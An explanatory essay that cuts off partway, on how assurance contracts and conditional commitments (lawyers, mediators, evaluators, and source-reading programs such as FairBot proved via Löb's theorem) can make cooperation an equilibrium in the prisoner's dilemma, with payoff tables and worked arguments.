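# Assurance contracts in the prisoner's dilemma: what checking commitments before play can achieve

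## What is an assurance contract, and why are promises not enough in a prisoner's dilemma?

An assurance contract is an agreement that binds the people who sign it only if all the parties, or a stated number of them, sign. Economists developed the idea mainly for public goods such as flood defences, which protect everyone in the area whether or not they helped to pay. It also bears on the prisoner's dilemma, the puzzle of how two people can cooperate when they will meet only once and each does better by betraying the other.

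### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is usually traced to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the prison story. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold Tanya and Cinque in separate cells after a bank robbery, and a prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

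Numbers can stand in for the sentences, with higher numbers better. Tanya's payoff comes first in each cell and Cinque's second.

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives her more whatever he does. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Cinque. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

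A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by changing only their own action. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium either. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in the table.

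The argument requires only that Tanya know her own payoffs. Even if she knew nothing about Cinque's preferences, or thought him a fool, defecting would still be her better reply.

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including guilt and sympathy. A decent person who would feel so guilty about betraying an accomplice that the 5 for doing it felt worse than the 3 for mutual cooperation is therefore playing a different game. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the prison story hides this, since hardly anyone is truly indifferent to a partner's extra years in jail. He replaces the accomplice with an alien agent that wants only paperclips, and makes the human prize a cure for billions of sick people, so that readers can feel what it is like to really prefer defecting against a cooperator.

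### The stag hunt

That other game differs in one number. Lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone:

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Tanya defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya now does better by cooperating too (3 against 2). If he defects, she does better by defecting (1 against 0). Neither action dominates, and the game has two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, of which both players prefer the first. This game is usually called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is also called the assurance game, because each player needs only assurance that the other will cooperate.

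Let *p* be the probability Tanya assigns to Cinque cooperating, and assume it is the same whichever choice she makes. Cooperating is worth 3*p* to her in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so she should cooperate whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. This exceeds the value of cooperating by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every value of *p* and grows as *p* grows. Reassuring Tanya about Cinque's intentions therefore makes her more willing to cooperate in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it only increases what she stands to gain by defecting.

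### What a promise changes

Suppose Tanya and Cinque can talk before they choose. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) offer two tests for whether a listener should believe a message about the speaker's plans. A message is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

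In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. If Cinque believes Tanya and cooperates, she gets 5 by breaking her promise and 3 by keeping it. She also wants him to believe her whatever she plans to do, since his cooperation raises her payoff from 0 to 3 if she cooperates and from 1 to 5 if she defects. And even if Cinque is certain that she will keep her promise, he has no reason to cooperate in return.

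Promises have a better chance of working in the stag hunt. If Tanya thinks that Cinque believes her promise, she expects him to cooperate, which makes cooperating her own best reply. The promise is therefore self-committing. It still isn't self-signaling, because Tanya would want him to cooperate even if she planned to defect (she would get 2 instead of 1). The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the listener therefore learns nothing from such a promise. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that the argument was strong but suspected that talk would help a good deal anyway.

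Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. They played ten rounds, each with a randomly drawn partner. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair marked their intended action on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Across three versions of the stag hunt, both players cooperated in 86% of pairings with a message and in 16% without one.

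Charness also ran the prisoner's dilemma as a control, to see whether people would keep a written promise simply because they had written it. In 90 pairings, 71 senders announced that they would cooperate, but only 7 of them did. Both players cooperated in 2 of the 90 pairings.

Talk helps in a stag hunt, but how much depends on the setting, so the 86% result is less secure than it looks. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found agreements fragile in games where each player wants the other to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves. When both players could send messages, participants chose the cooperative action 42% of the time, against 19% with no messages. Charness's figure fell to 38% when senders had to choose their action before writing the message. Talk could do almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by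 defecting even if the other cooperates.

One complication is that experimenters pay in money, but people also care about other things. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they were in a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if the other person does. The Barcelona participants evidently had little of this desire. The other complication is repetition. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), players who could chat during a repeated prisoner's dilemma kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate. A player who breaks a promise can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. A game played only once lacks this deterrent, which makes it the hard case for promises.

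### From promises to binding conditions

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the players in a prisoner's dilemma already have all the information there is, so better communication cannot help them. They lack a way to commit themselves.

An unconditional commitment doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Tanya binds herself to cooperate whatever Cinque does. He then gets 3 if he cooperates and 5 if he defects, so he defects and leaves her with 0. Her commitment has to depend on his. If she could bind herself to cooperate if and only if he does, she would defect if he did, and he would get only 1 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, so he would cooperate.

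But the players move at the same time, so Tanya can't make her action depend on Cinque's move. She may, however, be able to see what Cinque has *committed* to before either of them moves. A *conditional commitment* is a binding rule that fixes a player's action as a function of what others have committed to. An assurance contract collects such commitments and puts them all into force at once.

### The assurance contract

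An assurance contract specifies an action and a threshold number of pledges. Each party pledges to take the action if the threshold is met. The *check* verifies each party's commitment before anyone has to act. If there are enough pledges, the contract *activates* and its terms apply to everyone who pledged. Otherwise, it has no effect.

LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of a pledge to attend a protest if 100,000 people make the same pledge. If only 99,999 people pledge, nobody has to go. On the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, campaigners for an international treaty on AI ask people to pledge to march in Washington, and will schedule the march only if 100,000 do. They argue that a large march can be powerful, while a small one can send the wrong message. A 2026 post, *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, put the count at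 a little over 1,000, so none of those people has to march yet.

Whether a pledge like this is enough depends on which game the marchers are in. Some are in a stag hunt. They would gladly join a crowd of 100,000 but dread joining a crowd of fifty, so the contract gives them the assurance they were missing. Others are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they want the march to happen but would rather stay home while everyone else goes.

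Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the two motives for defecting, following a distinction he credits to a 1967 paper by Amartya Sen. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the assurance problem is the fear of getting 0 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, and the free-rider problem is the temptation to get 5 instead of 3 by defecting on a cooperator.

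His example is a town that will flood unless the residents build a dike six feet high. A resident who works while the others stay away loses 100. If everyone works, each gets 900, but a resident who stays home while the others build gets 950. The mayor then announces that the dike will go ahead if and only if everyone in town agrees to contribute. Because work starts only with full agreement, nobody can lose 100 by working alone or get 950 by staying home. A threshold below unanimity would let some residents free ride again. If all the others agree, each resident chooses between 900 and nothing.

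Universal refusal is also a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by agreeing if they expect someone else to refuse. Tabarrok regards this as a serious weakness of ordinary assurance contracts.

### Three jobs

The mayor's scheme also takes for granted that a resident who agrees to work will then turn up and dig. If residents could sign and stay at home, the 950 would be back within reach. A contract that is to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has three jobs to do, and it is easy to run them together:

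- It has to make each pledge conditional on the others, so that nobody ends up cooperating alone.
- It has to verify the pledges. Otherwise Cinque could pretend to a commitment he hadn't made, and Tanya would find herself the only one with an obligation.
- It has to make the pledges stick after activation, when the moment comes to act on them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the hardest part of an assurance contract is getting the players to keep their pledges. Once the contract has activated, Tanya has excellent reason to think that Cinque will cooperate, so *p* is close to 1 and the advantage of defecting, 1 + *p*, is close to its maximum of 2. She therefore has the most to gain from breaking her pledge when the check succeeds, unless something holds her to it.

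Everyday assurance contracts leave this job to a third party. A court can fine whoever breaks the agreement. On the payoffs above, any fine of more than 2 would be enough, because defecting would then bring less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperating would be the better reply to both. Escrow removes the option to defect. A crowdfunding site, for example, takes backers' money when they pledge and then either passes it on or refunds it, so they can't change their minds later. Dafoe and colleagues call devices like the fine "soft", because they change a party's incentives, and devices like escrow "hard", because they take actions away.

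The protest pledge has neither a court nor a deposit to enforce it, so it can work only to the extent that people who pledge want to march in a large crowd. In a true prisoner's dilemma, by definition, each party prefers to defect even if the other cooperates. Without a court or someone to hold a deposit, the two parties need something else to make them keep their commitments. One option is hardware that carries out the commitment for them. Another is an updateless policy, which an agent chooses based on its starting beliefs and still follows after learning that defecting would now benefit it.

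## How does checking everyone's commitment before play change the game?

Suppose for now that nobody can break a commitment and that the check never makes a mistake. Before playing the prisoner's dilemma, Tanya and Cinque each get a copy of a contract that obliges both to cooperate if both sign. Each decides whether to sign without seeing what the other does. If the check finds two signatures, the contract takes effect and each gets 3. If it finds fewer, the contract binds nobody, and they play the original dilemma, in which both defect and each gets 1.

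### Sign or stay out

Adding the contract creates a new game, with a choice between signing and staying out:

| | Cinque signs | Cinque stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Tanya stays out** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque signs, Tanya gets 3 by signing and 1 by staying out. If he stays out, she gets 1 either way. Signing is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than staying out and sometimes better. If she thinks Cinque will sign with probability *q*, signing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, on average, and staying out is worth 1, so she should sign if there is any chance that he will. Trusting Cinque more now raises her gain from signing, whereas in the original dilemma it only raised her gain from defecting.

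The difference arises because Tanya can no longer get 0 by cooperating with a defector or 5 by defecting against a cooperator.

The game has only two Nash equilibria: both players sign, or neither does, just as universal refusal was an equilibrium in the mayor's dike scheme. There are no others because if one player signs with any positive probability, the other strictly prefers to sign.

The 1s in the table depend on both players defecting when the contract lapses. Defecting is the dominant choice at that point, but suppose Tanya thought Cinque would sign and then cooperate out of goodwill even if she didn't sign. She would do better to stay out, defect and collect 5. The contract works only if a signer is willing to defect when the other party stays out.

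The rule that one signature alone has no effect also matters. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) studies contracts in which signers give up some of their own payoff if they defect. It sets the loss at the most a player could gain by defecting, plus one unit, which comes to 3 on the payoffs used here. Against a cooperator, a signer then gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting; against a defector, the payoffs are 0 and −2. Signers therefore cooperate. If the contract bound each signer even if the other player didn't sign, and only Tanya signed, she would cooperate, Cinque would defect, and they would get 0 and 5. Signing would then amount to cooperating, so the choice of whether to sign would itself be a prisoner's dilemma.

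Fligler notes that players might stay out in the hope that others will sign, and suggests that the contract take effect only if everyone signs. In the abstract, Fligler calls signing "strictly dominant" under this rule, but the paper defines dominance by comparing the equilibria with and without the contract. Signing is only weakly dominant in the usual sense, because a player whose partner stays out gets a payoff of 1 whether or not they sign.

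The players can also draft the terms themselves. In the game from *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each player first proposes an action for themselves. Both see the proposals and then decide whether to commit to the pair. If both commit, they carry out what they proposed, and otherwise they choose freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Suppose Cinque proposes to cooperate, commits only if Tanya has proposed the same, and defects unless both commit. Tanya gets 3 if she does the same. If she proposes to defect, or rejects the plan, she gets at most 1. But if Cinque rejects every plan, Tanya's proposal makes no difference, so universal refusal is an equilibrium of this game too.

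### A general model of commitment devices

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general model of such games. Each player picks a *device*, which will choose the player's action. Every device has a *response function*, a list of the actions it will take against each device the other player might pick. The pair of devices therefore determines both actions and the resulting payoffs. Choosing devices is itself a game, and a pair of devices is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to another device.

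A device responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device takes. This restriction prevents circular conditions, in which each action depends on the other.

Shops use such devices when they advertise a price and promise to match any competitor's. Kalai and colleagues treat such an advertisement as a posted price plus a rule for responding to posted prices. If two shops both post $500 with a promise to match, a shop that posted $450 instead would win no customers from its rival, whose price would also fall to $450. Economists showed in the 1980s that such clauses can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. The shops then cooperate with each other, and their customers pay higher prices.

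Kalai and colleagues are most interested in commitments that nobody has to make. They call a set of devices *voluntary* if each player can still play the original game as though the devices didn't exist. For every action, the player must have a neutral device that meets two conditions:

- It takes that action whatever device the other player picks.
- The other player's devices can't tell it apart from the player's other neutral devices.

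The second condition protects the privacy of people who don't commit. If Cinque could pick a device that detected what an uncommitted Tanya was about to do, they would no longer be playing the original game.

### The flexible lawyer

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the model with a divorce. He and she can each be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a lawyer, and lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect, which gives each of them four options. Here are the sixteen cells with the payoffs filled in, hers first:

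| | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He cooperates, no lawyer | He defects, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She hires a flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **She hires a tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **She cooperates, no lawyer** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **She defects, no lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Kalai and colleagues claim that hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, and her payoffs confirm it. A flexible lawyer gets her 3, 1, 5 and 1 across the four columns. A tough lawyer gets her 1, 1, 5 and 1, as does defecting without a lawyer. Cooperating without a lawyer gets her 0, 0, 3 and 0, which is worse in every column. Hiring a flexible lawyer therefore gives her the same payoff as defecting, except when he has also hired one, when it gives her 2 more. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for him.

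If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching. The table has four other equilibria, which correspond to "nobody signs". In these, each spouse either hires a tough lawyer or defects without a lawyer, and both get a payoff of 1.

The flexible lawyer defects against any spouse who turns up without a lawyer, even one who cooperates, because the privacy condition prevents the lawyer from telling unrepresented cooperators and defectors apart. If a wife's lawyer cooperated with an unrepresented husband, he could defect and get 5 while she got 0. An unrepresented husband who cooperates against the flexible lawyer therefore gets 0 while his wife gets 5. To avoid this, he has to commit to cooperating where her lawyer can see it.

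A single mediator can replace both lawyers. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) studies mediators that act for any player who agrees to it. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player can cooperate, defect or hand the choice to the mediator, which cooperates if both players have handed over their choices and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used here, handing over the choice earns 3 against someone who does the same, 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Defecting earns 1, 5 and 1 against the same three opponents, so committing is again weakly dominant. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, a player can't pretend to commit and then deviate, because the mediator makes the move. This is one way to get the binding commitments that the rest of this analysis assumes.

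### Why weaker tools fail

The flexible lawyer binds her client and also responds to whom the other side has hired. If she only bound her client, mutual cooperation would fail. As before, Cinque defects if Tanya binds herself to cooperate. If she binds herself to defect, he defects too, because he gets 1 instead of 0. If she binds herself to a lottery that cooperates with probability *x*, cooperating is worth 3*x* to Cinque and defecting is worth 1 + 4*x*, so he still defects. No unconditional commitment by one side therefore leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though Zhu and colleagues note that such commitments can help in other games, where giving up a threat may encourage others to cooperate.

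A shared signal has the opposite problem, since it coordinates the players without binding them. Traffic lights are the standard example. A driver who sees red knows that the cross traffic has green, so stopping is in the driver's own interest. Robert Aumann generalised the idea in 1974 with *correlation devices*, which draw a recommendation for each player from a known probability distribution. The players are free to ignore their recommendations, and they are in a *correlated equilibrium* if none of them expects to gain by doing so while the others follow theirs.

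A traffic light that signals Tanya and Cinque to cooperate would not get them to do so. If Tanya expects Cinque to obey, she gets 3 by obeying and 5 by defecting. A light that sometimes signaled one of them to defect would not work either. Whatever Tanya infers from her signal about Cinque's choice, she gets at least 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so she will ignore any signal to cooperate. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

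Kalai and colleagues explain why devices can do more than signals. Once Tanya has received her signal, nothing she does can affect Cinque's action, but if she changes her device, his device may respond. When both have flexible lawyers and she fires hers in order to defect, his lawyer turns aggressive, and her payoff falls from 3 to 1 instead of rising to the 5 she hoped for.

### When one conditional commitment is enough

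In the examples so far, both sides make conditional commitments. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), a short history and analysis of the subject, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, who first studied conditional commitments in the prisoner's dilemma. But according to the paper, only one player at a time in Howard's book can make their action depend on the other's, while the other plays a fixed action.

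It can be enough for one player to have a conditional device. Suppose that only Tanya has one, and it commits her to cooperate if Cinque has bound himself to cooperate and to defect otherwise. If Cinque knows this before he chooses, he gets 3 by binding himself to cooperate and at most 1 by doing anything else. He can safely commit unconditionally because her commitment is already in place. He *strictly* prefers to bind himself, so indifference can't keep them at mutual defection.

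It is essential that he knows Tanya has the device. Suppose he can't see it, and thinks there is a probability *r* that she has it and that she will defect otherwise. Binding himself to cooperate is worth 3*r* to him and staying free to defect is worth 1, so he should bind himself only if *r* is above one third. He needs much less confidence to join an assurance contract, because signing doesn't oblige him to do anything if nobody else signs.

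Knowing that the other player has committed also helps when both have to sign. If Tanya signs first and shows Cinque her signature, he gets 3 if he signs and 1 if he doesn't, so he signs. She can work this out in advance, so she signs. The players might both fail to sign mainly when they decide at the same time, or when the second player can't see what the first has done.

One reason to use contracts that need everyone's consent is that conditional commitments may be hard to make alone. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that they usually are, probably because they bind a party to a more complex pattern of behaviour than a fixed action. They also suspect that most conditional commitment devices in society need the consent of several parties. A set of individual conditional commitments can nevertheless be equivalent to one unconditional joint commitment. For example, two flexible lawyers, once hired,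 have the same effect as a signed contract to cooperate.

### Is the result just another assurance game?

Wein (2010), in *Assuring Cooperation*, objects that real-life solutions to the prisoner's dilemma always move people into an assurance game, where cooperation can still fail. Thomas Hobbes's solution was a sovereign who punishes defectors. But a sovereign has authority only if enough people take the sovereign seriously, so each subject should obey only if enough others will. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that rational people should become *constrained maximizers*, who cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. Wein replies that before joining them, a person needs to know that enough others have joined and be able to tell who they are.

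As Wein worries, the sign-or-stay-out game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and signing benefits a player only if the other also signs. But signing is less risky than cooperating in the stag hunt, where a player who cooperates alone gets 0 when defecting would have brought 1. That is why Tanya needed *p* to be above one half there. A player who signs alone gets the same 1 as a player who stays out, so any chance that Cinque will sign, however small, gives Tanya reason to sign. Most of the force of Wein's objection comes from the loss a player suffers by cooperating alone, and a contract that lapses unless everyone signs removes that loss.

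Small changes can bring it back, though. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of their paper, Kalai and colleagues assume that the lawyers' fees are negligible. Suppose instead that signing costs 0.2 whether or not the contract activates. Signing is then worth 0.8 + 2*q*, which beats staying out only if *q* is above one tenth. Signing is no longer weakly dominant, because a lone signer gets 0.8 instead of 1. Tanya is back in something like a stag hunt, though with a low threshold for signing. Charging the 0.2 only on activation would avoid this, since a lone signer would again lose nothing and two signers would get 2.8 each. Paying lone signers a small bonus as well would make signing strictly dominant.

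The other complication is that there may be more than one contract to sign. Kalai and colleagues imagine a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, each of which takes effect only if buyer and seller both choose it. Suppose Tanya and Cinque can choose between two contracts, A and B, both of which oblige them to cooperate. Tanya gets 3 if they sign the same contract but only 1 if they sign different ones, so neither choice is weakly dominant any longer. If the two can't communicate, they may well sign different contracts.

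Talk can solve this problem. Suppose Tanya says that she will sign A. If Cinque believes her, he will sign A, which gives her a reason to sign it too. She also wants him to believe her only if she is telling the truth, because if she were going to sign B, she would want him to sign B as well. Her message is therefore both self-committing and self-signaling, unlike a promise to cooperate in the dilemma itself, which is neither. Kalai and colleagues think it fairly likely that people who can talk will settle on the same contract, as buyers and sellers do every day. Agreement is harder when the contracts divide the gains differently. Their theorem implies that a rich enough set of commitment devices supports many such divisions as equilibria, and Tanya and Cinque may not want the same one.

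## How can two promises of the form "I will if you will" be settled?

In the contracts described so far, Tanya's obligation depended on whether Cinque had signed, which the check could establish before either moved. But people often make looser conditional promises, such as "I'll cooperate if you do", where the condition is what the other person does. If Tanya and Cinque both promise this, each needs to know the other's action before choosing their own.

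### Too many answers, or none

Suppose Tanya and Cinque each promise to do whatever the other does. They keep their promises if they both cooperate, but also if they both defect, so the promises don't determine whether they get 3 each or 1 each. Now suppose Tanya promises to do whatever Cinque does, while he promises to do the opposite of whatever she does. They can't both keep their promises, because hers requires their actions to be the same and his requires them to differ.

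Kalai and colleagues give a commercial version of the second problem. Two shops advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible.

David Gauthier's constrained maximizers, who cooperate only if the other player would cooperate in return, have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it isn't clear what, if anything, a program following this rule would do when it met a copy of itself. Peter Danielson wrote a program that approximates the rule and cooperates with its copy, but it still can't reach a decision against some opponents.

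### Howard's levels

In 1971, Nigel Howard solved this by arranging commitments in levels, so that a rule can refer only to choices on the level below. On the first level, Tanya and Cinque each cooperate or defect. On the second, Cinque picks a rule for responding to Tanya's action. He has four to choose from: always cooperate, always defect, copy her, or do the opposite. On the third, Tanya picks a rule for responding to Cinque's rule. Her rule must specify an action for each of his four rules, so she has 16 to choose from.

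Every combination of rules now has a definite outcome, because the two rules together determine Tanya's action, and her action then determines Cinque's. Suppose Cinque chooses to copy, and Tanya's rule is to cooperate with a copier and defect against anyone else. Both then cooperate and get 3. If Cinque switches to always defecting, he gets 1. If he switches to either of the other rules, he cooperates while Tanya defects, and he gets 0. If Tanya switches to a rule that defects against copiers, Cinque copies her defection and she gets 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

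But this works only if one player copies and the other rewards copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of how they would choose these roles and the level on which to play. Howard's hierarchy removes the circularity, but it leaves the players with a new coordination problem.

### Responding to the commitment

Kalai and colleagues do without the levels, because their commitment devices respond to each other and never to the resulting actions. Advertisements written this way can determine prices. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut *posted* prices by $50, both sell at $450. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper, or some legal authority, should reject any advertisement that would leave the price undetermined when paired with some advertisement a competitor may place.

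The flexible lawyer fits this model only because Kalai and colleagues assume that lawyers know one another's types. If the players draft their own commitments instead, somebody has to work out whether a given draft is "flexible", meaning that it cooperates with other flexible drafts. This definition is circular too, so the original problem recurs when writing into one commitment a test for whether another is flexible.

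### A neutral evaluator

Players can avoid the problem by letting a third party do the recognising. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, players can submit their rules to a computer or a trusted person, who looks for pairs of actions that obey both rules. If one such pair is at least as good for everyone as any other such pair, the players have an agreement and the third party puts it into effect. Two matchers therefore get mutual cooperation, since both prefer it to mutual defection. A matcher and a mismatcher have no agreement, and in the paper's basic model both get the worst payoff in the game, which here is 0.

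Matching is an equilibrium under these rules. If Cinque promises to match, Tanya gets 3 by matching or cooperating outright, 1 by defecting outright and 0 by mismatching.

The evaluator can settle assurance contracts by finding the largest group of signers whose conditions are all met. Suppose Tanya and Cinque will each join a march if at least one other person does, and Rosa will join only if three others do. The evaluator starts by assuming that all three will march. Rosa has only two companions, so the evaluator strikes her out. Tanya and Cinque still have each other, so the evaluator stops there and they march. The evaluator can't have missed a larger group, because anyone struck out had too few companions even when more people were included.

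This works because an extra marcher never makes anyone's condition fail. A condition such as "I'll march only if Cinque doesn't" would break the procedure, just as the mismatcher did. An organiser can avoid this problem by accepting only conditions that extra signatures can never make fail.

The evaluator settles the promises that people submit, but it can't make them submit any. Both sides also have to trust it. The remaining solutions have no evaluator. Instead, each commitment examines the other directly.

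### Programs that look for their own text

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's source code before cooperating or defecting on its player's behalf. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a Nash equilibrium between programs a *program equilibrium*.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee published this idea in 1984, J. V. Howard (not the Howard of the levels) in 1988, and Tennenholtz again in 2004. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation. The program needs to know its own text to make the comparison.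 Programmers can arrange this with a *quine*, a program that reproduces its own source code.

*loebian cooperation version 2* gives a short proof that the program is a best reply to itself. If Tanya and Cinque both submit it, both get 3. If Cinque submits any other text, Tanya's program defects, so he gets at most 1. This avoids circularity because the program only compares the two texts and doesn't have to predict what the other program will do.

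Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support not only mutual cooperation but roughly any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure with everyone else trying to punish them. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, from February 2026, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives a lopsided example, in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. On the payoffs used here, the first player gets 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects against any program with a different text, which would leave the first player with at most 1.

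Comparing texts prevents cooperation if the programs differ by even one character. Suppose Cinque types an extra space in his copy of the program. The space doesn't change how the program runs, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. The same happens if Tanya writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect" and Cinque writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players can avoid this by agreeing on an exact text beforehand, but they are very unlikely to write identical programs independently.

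A program could also carry a list of acceptable texts, but its author would have to foresee every program worth cooperating with. Looser tests on the text are worse, because they are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries looked for particular words in their opponent's code. The winner, as he remembers it, contained those words and defected.

A better program would respond to what its opponent does. It could run the opponent's program and copy the result. But if both players submit such a program, Tanya's runs Cinque's, which runs Tanya's, and so on for ever.

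### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A proof can show what a program will do without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs.

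No opponent can exploit FairBot if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. An opponent gets 5 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate too.

Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is not obvious, because each is looking for a proof about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their rules, as they were for the two matchers. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

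Write □*P* for the statement "there is a proof of *P*" and PA ⊢ *P* for "Peano arithmetic proves *P*". Löb's theorem then reads:

If PA ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then PA ⊢ *P*.

In words, if the system can prove that *P* is true whenever *P* is provable, then it can prove *P*. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, though one might expect it to. It can prove □*P* → *P* only for statements that it can already prove.

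FairBot's rule makes its own cooperation one of those statements. Let *A* be the statement that Tanya's FairBot cooperates with Cinque's, and let *B* be the statement that Cinque's cooperates with Tanya's. The proof by Barasz and colleagues then runs as follows, with every step carried out inside Peano arithmetic:

1. Cinque's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Tanya's will, so □*A* → *B*. In the same way, □*B* → *A*.
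2. Therefore, if both *A* and *B* have proofs, both are true: (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" can easily be turned into a proof of each part: □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "*A* and *B*" in place of *P*. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "*A* and *B*".

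Since the proof exists, each FairBot finds that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Neither has to wait for the other to finish.

Two FairBots both cooperate rather than both defect because each looks for a proof that the other will *cooperate*. The argument does not depend on what the two actions are called, so if each program instead looked for a proof that the other would defect, and defected when it found one, the same argument would show that both defect. Filan compares choosing which proof to look for with setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where the trick is to set up the good one.

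A similar program with an easier proof cooperates if it can prove that *its own cooperation implies* its opponent's. This rule is close to Gauthier's, and Oesterheld (2022) credits the program to Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. When the program faces an exact copy, it has to prove only that if the program cooperates, the program cooperates. This is trivially true, so both copies cooperate.

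A stray space doesn't change what either program does, because it doesn't affect what anyone can prove about the code. Barasz and colleagues add that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms.

As described, FairBot isn't a working program, because no program can always determine whether a statement has a proof. A practical version has to stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks every proof up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

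### PrudentBot

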